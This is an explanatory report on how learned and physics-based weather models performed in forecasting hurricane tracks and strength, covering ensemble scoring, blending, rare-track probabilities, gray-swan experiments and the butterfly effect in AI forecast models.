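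*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a comparison of the ensembles that the forecasting company HurriLab made after the storm. Both physics-based ensembles, ECMWF's ENS and the American GEFS, favoured a weaker and slower storm. Their landfalls were too far west and at least 24 hours late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. The learned ensembles favoured a stronger, faster storm further east. DeepMind's forecast from three days ahead predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. A one-day error in landfall time can matter as much as a 300-kilometre error in location to people deciding when to evacuate.

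HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy scores, and they fell into three groups:

1. All current versions of DeepMind's model, almost level with each other.
2. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, and NOAA's learned ensemble, AI-GEFS, which was in its first hurricane season.
3. The physics-based ENS and GEFS, a long way behind.

The table gives the expected energy score in kilometres for a simple case, a large ensemble whose members form a bell-shaped cloud with the same standard deviation in every direction. Lower scores are better.

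| Distance from the centre of the cloud to the real storm | Standard deviation 50 km | 100 km | 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 33 | 44 | 77 |
| 300 km | 260 | 229 | 198 |

A narrow ensemble scores best when the average track is right, but a wide one is penalised less when the average is wrong by 300 kilometres. DeepMind's very low scores for Isaias therefore mean that its ensemble members were close to both the real storm and each other. The near tie among DeepMind's versions is also expected under the fair score if they differ mainly in number of members.

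HurriLab's scores do not show why the models differed, but a poor ECMWF analysis cannot account for most of the difference between AIFS ENS and ENS. Both take their starting states from the same physics-based assimilation system, yet AIFS ENS did much better. The cause more likely lies in how the models predict the atmosphere's evolution from those states. The physics-based models may have kept Isaias too weak, so that winds lower in the atmosphere steered it westward in those forecasts. This probably explains only part of the difference, because AIFS also makes storms too weak and still had a good track.

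The gap between DeepMind and the other learned ensembles is harder to explain. Training on storm records is unlikely to be the main cause, because it improved tracks only slightly in the 2023 experiments. DeepMind's advantage on Isaias more likely came from better forecasts of the surrounding winds, though an advantage on a single storm could also be luck.

Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab in June 2026, previously led the introduction of AI models at the NHC. He also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

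### Good tracks and good probabilities

One accurate forecast from a confident ensemble does not show that its confidence is generally justified. The NHC's tables do not test this either, because they score only the ensemble's average position.

Average track error does not measure whether an ensemble's spread is correct. DeepMind's three-day Atlantic error averaged 123 kilometres. If the errors follow a circular normal distribution, their standard deviation is 98 kilometres in each direction, and a storm has about a 6 per cent chance of passing more than 150 kilometres to the right of the average track. An ensemble with the same average track but half the correct spread would put that chance at about 0.1 per cent. Its probabilities would give almost no warning to a port 150 kilometres to the right of the track, but its published track error would be the same.

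There is little live evidence on this point. The energy scores for Isaias cover only one storm, and the *Nature* paper has no probability scores for 2025. According to the review file for Alet and colleagues, one referee had separately evaluated the model's live forecasts and found that they gave better probabilities for storm strength and rapid intensification than existing models did. The referee gave no figures and did not mention track probabilities. The main evidence is therefore still the retrospective finding that WeatherNext Cyclones was better calibrated than ENS in 2023 and 2024.

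### Where learned models did worse

DeepMind's clearest weakness in live use was forecasting storm strength in the eastern Pacific. Its average wind error there in 2025 was 12.9 knots at three days, against 10.5 for the official forecast. At five days it was 16.7 knots, against 14.2 for the official forecast and 12.0 for the better version of HAFS. In the Atlantic, its strength forecasts were also less accurate than the official ones at 12 hours, when forecasters benefit most from the latest aircraft and satellite reports. NHC director Michael Brennan said DeepMind's strength forecast for Isaias was not as good as the NHC's own.

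During Hurricane Erin in August 2025, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error for the first three days, but HAFS did better at longer lead times, according to WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025).

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, exposed another weakness. DeepMind's forecasts had much lower track errors than any others, including the official one. But its early runs jumped around far more than the NHC's forecasts did, before the forecast track moved east towards the islands in the last three days. A sound ensemble can also jump between runs, so judging the Lowell forecasts would require the spread of each run as well as its average track. Even a justified jump can cause problems, since emergency managers may have to reverse a decision six hours after making it.

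In 2025, ECMWF's learned model was close to DeepMind's in track accuracy, but it forecast storm strength less accurately than a simple baseline that uses past storm behaviour, according to Lowry. The AIFS-TC correction was built for the single forecast, so ECMWF's learned ensemble was still likely to underestimate storm strength in 2026.

No published account describes a storm for which DeepMind's track forecast failed as badly as the GFS's did for Melissa. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the NHC's report gives storm-by-storm errors for its own forecasts but not for the models, and press coverage tends to focus on successes.

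### GenCast and WeatherNext 3

There appears to be no published verification of GenCast's live storm forecasts in 2025 or 2026. The operational version, WeatherNext Gen, is not in the NHC's 2025 tables. The 2025 study examined the sharpness of its fields, and the *Nature* paper evaluates its storm forecasts only for 2023 and 2024.

In the 2023 tests, GenCast's two-day track error was about the same as the three-day error of the one-pass design behind WeatherNext Cyclones. If that gap carried over to 2025, GenCast's two-day Atlantic error would have been roughly 120 kilometres, about the same as the European single forecast's. For storm strength, Alet and colleagues had to estimate GenCast's winds from its central pressure with a tuned formula. The live successes of 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence for generative ensembles in general, but only indirect evidence for diffusion.

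By September 2026 Weather Lab was also showing tracks from an experimental 64-member ensemble made with WeatherNext 3. Rasp and colleagues have published a description of that hourly system. Lowry does not report this ensemble's errors separately. DeepMind's versions nearly tied on Isaias, so there is no sign there that the newest one had better tracks, though a single storm would be unlikely to reveal a small improvement.

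### Combining the guidance

According to the National Weather Service, the NHC introduced AI models into its operations in 2025, after testing them with partners, and forecasters began to use them in their decisions as they gained experience. Brennan says forecasters blend the best models, then add continuity from one forecast to the next and explain the hazards. Forecasters accept some loss of accuracy for that continuity. Between 2023 and 2025, the official four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate as a standard consensus and changed less between cycles.

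Blending works when the models make different mistakes. Let a be the typical error of the better model, b that of the weaker one, and ρ the correlation between their errors. If the better model has weight w, the blend's squared error is

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

The weaker model should get a positive weight only if ρ is less than a/b. The table shows this comparison for DeepMind's model and the European model in the 2025 Atlantic season, using their average errors in kilometres and assuming a correlation of 0.5.

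| Lead time | DeepMind | European | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 123 | 190 | 137 | 121 (88% DeepMind) |
| 5 days | 321 | 323 | 279 | 279 (50% each) |

At three days an equal blend is worse than DeepMind alone, and the best blend is barely better. At five days the models are about equally accurate, and blending reduces the error by 13 per cent. This fits the NHC's results, in which the corrected consensus was less accurate than DeepMind at three days and more accurate at five. The real correlation between the two models' errors may be higher than 0.5, because both start from ECMWF's analyses. At three days, if the correlation were above 0.65, the European model would add nothing to the blend.

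By the same reasoning, a consensus without DeepMind's model should gain a lot from including it. One referee's summary of the *Nature* paper lists a benefit to the operational consensus among the paper's results. The gain should depend on how quickly the weights adapt, because a corrected consensus bases its weights on past performance, and a model in its first season has very little track record.

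The NHC displayed NOAA's learned ensemble, AI-GEFS, beside DeepMind's for Tropical Storm Gabrielle in September 2025, and AI-GEFS became operational that December. NOAA also runs a hybrid ensemble that combines AI-GEFS members with the physics-based members of GEFS. Neither NOAA ensemble has yet run through a season that the NHC has fully verified.

Pooling keeps both sets of tracks, whereas a consensus reduces them to one. Take a storm like Isaias, with learned members centred on the true landfall and physics-based members centred 300 kilometres to the west. Suppose the standard deviations along the coast are 80 and 120 kilometres. With equal numbers of each, the pooled standard deviation is

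√( (80² + 120²)/2 + 300²/4 ) = 181 km

Pooling would have made the forecast for Isaias worse. The average landfall in the pooled ensemble is 150 kilometres too far west, between the two groups, where relatively few members go. The probability of a strike near the true landfall is a little over half what the learned ensemble alone would give. If the physics-based members had been right, pooling would have kept their track in the forecast when the learned ensemble had almost no members there. Whether that protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often the learned ensemble fails, and two seasons are too few to measure this.

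## Rare tracks and unprecedented storms

If a storm reaches a port in two of 50 ensemble members and stays at sea in the rest, the forecast probability of it reaching the port is 4 per cent. Fifty members may be too few to estimate the model's own odds accurately (sampling error), and those odds may also differ from the real ones (model error). Adding members reduces sampling error but not model error.

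### How many members a rare track needs

Suppose the model gives a certain track a probability p, and each of N members is an independent draw. The chance that no member takes that track is

(1 − p)ᴺ

and the standard error of the estimated probability is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

If a storm has a 2 per cent chance of taking a particular track, a 50-member ensemble misses that track 36 per cent of the time. Exactly one member takes it 37 per cent of the time, which gives the correct estimate of 2 per cent. Two members take it 19 per cent of the time, and three or more do so 8 per cent of the time.

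| Members | Chance that a 2% track is missing | Standard error for a 2% track | Chance that a 0.1% track is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 2.0 percentage points | 95% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.44 | 37% |
| 7,424 | almost zero | 0.16 | 0.06% |

A storm may still hit a coast that no ensemble member reaches. Even if the model's true probability of a storm hitting a port were 5.8 per cent, all 50 members would miss the port one time in 20. With 1,000 members, a port with a 0.3 per cent probability would be missed equally often.

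Sampling error matters most to people who should prepare at low probabilities. Suppose a hospital should evacuate whenever the risk from a storm is above 1 per cent, and the true risk is 2 per cent. In 36 per cent of 50-member ensembles, no member shows the storm arriving, so the hospital stays put. With 1,000 members, it stays put only about 1 per cent of the time. Estimating a 2 per cent probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 4,900 members, and a 0.1 per cent probability takes about 100,000.

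### When the model's odds are wrong

A small error in an ensemble's spread has a large effect on the probabilities at its edges. The table gives the chance that the storm passes beyond a given point on one side of the ensemble's centre. It assumes that the storm's real position and the ensemble both follow bell curves with the same centre, and that the ensemble is large enough to have no sampling error.

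| True chance | Ensemble spread 10% too small | Ensemble spread 10% too large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.25% |

With the narrower ensemble, adding members makes the estimate converge on 1.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Above about 145 members, this model error is larger than the sampling error, so going from 50 to 1,000 members gives a much steadier estimate that is still too low by nearly half.

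Finding such a fault by checking forecasts takes many storms. It takes about 1,000 independent forecasts to tell whether an event happens 2 per cent of the time or 1.1 per cent. Researchers can reach that number by pooling many places and storms, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much spread in one ocean and too little in another.

### One thousand members

Alet and colleagues report that 1,000-member ensembles of WeatherNext Cyclones capture rare events better than the usual 50-member ensembles. For Hurricane Milton in October 2024, they used 1,000 members to map the chance that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots would reach each place within four days. The larger ensemble is especially useful for such maps because the strongest winds cover a small area and few members predict them at any one place.

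The gain from increasing the ensemble from 50 to 1,000 members is what a larger sample would produce with any model. Both ensembles draw from the same distribution, so the gain does not show that the model's probabilities for rare events are correct.

The model's design also limits how much a larger ensemble helps. The members come from four separately trained networks, so if 1,000 members are divided equally, each network supplies 250. Suppose the four networks gave a track probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 5 per cent. Their average is 2 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points because the networks disagree. This standard error is more than twice the sampling error from 1,000 members, and only training more networks would reduce it.

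### Thousands of versions of one summer

The largest published set of learned storm forecasts is HENS, short for "huge ensemble". It has 7,424 members for each starting date from 1 June to 31 August 2023, and each member runs for 15 days. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* used it to study 33 storms. HENS runs FourCastNet, a deterministic network, so its members differ only because they use perturbed starting states and several separately trained copies of the network. The perturbations are bred vectors, patterns along which the model's forecasts diverge most readily. For Cyclone Biparjoy in the Indian Ocean, more than 7,000 members from each of ten consecutive starting dates contained a matching storm.

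The HENS tracks had a spread-to-error ratio near 0.9. If that ratio reflects too little spread and not a bias in position, it corresponds to the middle column of the table above, where a track with a true chance of 2 per cent gets a forecast probability of a little over 1 per cent. The uncertainty is large because the study covers only one summer. The ratio is also based only on the members that still had the storm. The researchers tuned the storm tracker on the same summer's storms, which raised its hit rate in ERA5 from 74 to 92 per cent, so the tracker would probably do somewhat worse in another year.

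The "diffusion" in the study's title has nothing to do with diffusion models. It means physical dispersal, the way a drop of ink spreads through water. The study fits the growth of the members' mean squared distance from their average position with a power of time:

mean squared distance ∝ tᵉ

An exponent of 1 corresponds to ordinary diffusion, in which each member receives independent random pushes that partly cancel, while an exponent of 2 corresponds to ballistic motion, in which each member keeps drifting in its own direction. A constant steering error of one metre per second displaces a storm by about 430 kilometres in five days. If the error keeps that size but changes direction at random every day, the displacement is typically about 190 kilometres.

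For the four storms the study examined most closely, the exponent was well above 1. This suggests that steering errors persist for days, so many tracks at the edge of an ensemble got there by drifting steadily away from the others. It also gives reason to expect that a newer analysis, with a more accurate steering flow, can rule out many unlikely tracks early.

The study also measures how far each individual track moves from its own earlier positions. The typical exponents ranged from 1.15 for Hurricane Jose to 1.99 for a short-lived depression in the eastern Pacific, and most were above 1.7. They mainly reflect how straight the tracks were. A storm moving steadily in the trade winds would have an exponent near 2 even if its forecast were certain, so the exponents reveal little about how uncertainty grows.

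### How much probability the real track receives

Another test measures how much probability an ensemble gave to the storm's observed position. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* applies it to storms that reached hurricane strength. It centers a small bell-shaped distribution on each member's forecast position and combines these into a map of probability density. The score is the negative logarithm of the density at the observed position, so lower is better, and a storm far from every member gets a much higher score. Each forecast starts 12 hours before the storm's first wind report, so many start before the storm has formed.

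| Storms from 2025 | Average score | Share of storms where the model beat ENS |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | 12.13 | about 90% |
| GenCast, operational version | 12.55 | 78% |
| ENS | 13.06 | – |

Because the score is a logarithm, a gap of 0.93 means that FGN typically put about 2.5 times as much probability density on the real position as ENS did, and GenCast about 1.7 times as much. The comparison covers 41 storms and uses the same tracker and 12-hour steps for every model. It therefore provides independent evidence from a recent season, which the 2019 tests could not, that GenCast's tracks are better than those of ENS.

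For 2021 to 2023, the version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ENS on 68 per cent of 106 storms, but its average advantage in density was about 20 per cent. It also benefited from the later observations in ERA5's midnight and noon states.

The score tests the whole distribution, not only 2 per cent tracks. At the edge of the ensemble, it depends partly on the width of the hills, which the researchers choose. The score also uses only the members that contain the storm and leaves out storms that too few members predicted, 12 of the 53 in 2025. The study found calibration errors in the operational models' wind fields too, so their better placement of storms does not guarantee reliable probabilities.

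### Storms stronger than any in training

A storm may also be unlike anything in a learned model's training data. Researchers call a physically possible event that has never appeared in the record a gray swan. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation by leaving strong storms out of the network's training data.

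They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 in five versions:

- One version saw all the data.
- One saw no state with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data.
- One lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms, to check whether the smaller training set alone did harm.
- Two lost the strong storms of only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

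Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 starting states per storm.

The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its members weakened the storm at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Almost all members of the version trained on the full data took the pressure below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in ERA5, though about a day late. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, the restricted version weakened the storm towards the strengths in that data. The version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the full one, so the restricted version did not fail because it had less data.

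Strong mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure stayed in the training data but did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than condensation. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The versions trained without strong storms from one basin predicted intensification for all the Category 5 storms tested there, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. In the western Pacific, the restricted version matched the full one for three of 13 storms. Forecasts may therefore still be useful for a coast with no record of a major hurricane if similar storms have struck elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same kind of transfer for Dubai's record rainfall in 2024.

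The restricted version's track errors were comparable to those of the full version. This is plausible because the large-scale winds that steer a rare Category 5 storm are not themselves rare. The finding is limited because FourCastNet is a deterministic model, and because a network that cannot strengthen a storm may also steer it with winds at the wrong height, as explained in the discussion of Melissa.

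The experiment also removed storms of unusual strength, not storms with unusual paths. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy turned west into the US East Coast in a way no other recorded hurricane had. To test whether a model can predict a kind of path missing from its training data, researchers could remove Sandy and every similar track from that data and then have the model forecast Sandy.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, instead searched for such storms using the gradients of a differentiable weather model. They looked for small changes to the starting state that would send Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, along a path like Sandy's. The search produced such a storm, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, and similar cases for four other Atlantic hurricanes. This shows that the model can produce such tracks but not how probable they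 are, because the search looked for the extreme outcome instead of drawing starting states at random. Sandy also falls within GenCast's training period, so a similar track would be rare but not new for that model.

Results for other extremes are less favourable to AI models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that physics-based models forecast such events better. Their work was motivated by events such as heatwaves and winter storms, where the main difficulty is forecasting how extreme the event will be. A tropical storm's position depends on more ordinary weather, so there is less reason to expect AI models to fail in the same way when forecasting tracks.

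### The missing butterfly effect

The way errors grow may also make the odds wrong. In a physics-based model, smaller starting errors grow faster at first, mainly in thunderstorms. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the observations are.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested the learned model Pangu-Weather. They shrank ECMWF's estimates of the error in one analysis to a thousandth of their size and ran five forecasts from the results. After three days, the wind variance across the forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than in the physics-based model ICON, so the spread, measured as standard deviation, was roughly 300 times too small.

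With starting errors of realistic size, the two models behaved much more alike. Pangu-Weather's spread shrank during the first day, then grew at a similar rate to ICON's, and was about 27 per cent lower than ICON's after three days. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* also found that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random perturbations, which take about four days to regain their original size. The choice of starting perturbations therefore matters for any ensemble built from such a network.

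In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six learned models, including the diffusion model GenCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. They gave every GenCast member the same sampling noise, so that the members differed only in their tiny starting errors. Those errors grew only slightly faster than usual at first. The extra growth was spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain, and Selz and Craig attribute it to numerical noise from the computation.

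*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* attributes the models' lack of rapid error growth to their training data, which leave out small, fast processes such as individual thunderstorms. Its clearest evidence comes from a simplified mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Twelve networks of the same design were trained on different amounts of detail from this system. Those trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but lacked the rapid error growth, while those trained on the full detail reproduced it but made forecasts about seven times worse.

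Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew faster and forecasts were useful for only two days. The one-hour result is harder to interpret because that version runs its network 24 times as often and accumulates more of its own errors.

No published test of this kind covers FGN, the design behind WeatherNext Cyclones. Such a test would have to give every member the same small random vectors, as Selz and Craig did with GenCast's noise. The closest evidence comes from other one-pass models. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, the spread of AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 at wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and more started out smaller than that of ENS, caught up after about 12 hours, and then grew at the same rate. These were ordinary ensembles,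 with full-sized differences between members, and all of them started on a single date.

### Whether it matters for tracks

The missing butterfly effect probably does little harm to most storm forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Today's errors are large enough to affect the large-scale winds and grow there directly, a process that learned models represent fairly well. GenCast and FGN also add new randomness at every step, which can stand in for the effects of small storms that their data do not resolve. The HENS results also suggest that the harm is small, because its track spread was close to its track error even though it uses the same type of FourCastNet network that failed the butterfly test.

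Small errors may matter more in some of the cases that produce rare tracks. Selz and Craig suggest that these errors could matter much more when a tropical storm turns into a mid-latitude storm, a change that often comes with recurvature and can make the weather downstream less predictable. Small errors might also matter more when steering winds are weak, since nearby thunderstorms then have more influence on the storm's path. Testing this would require comparing the tails and average spread of learned and physics-based ensembles across many such storms.

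The failure also affects research that uses learned models to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better observations. In ICON, reducing the starting errors brought diminishing gains, with a limit of about 12 to 13 days on Selz and Craig's measure. Several of the learned models showed no limit. A storm-track study based on one of those models could therefore overstate the benefit of very accurate observations.
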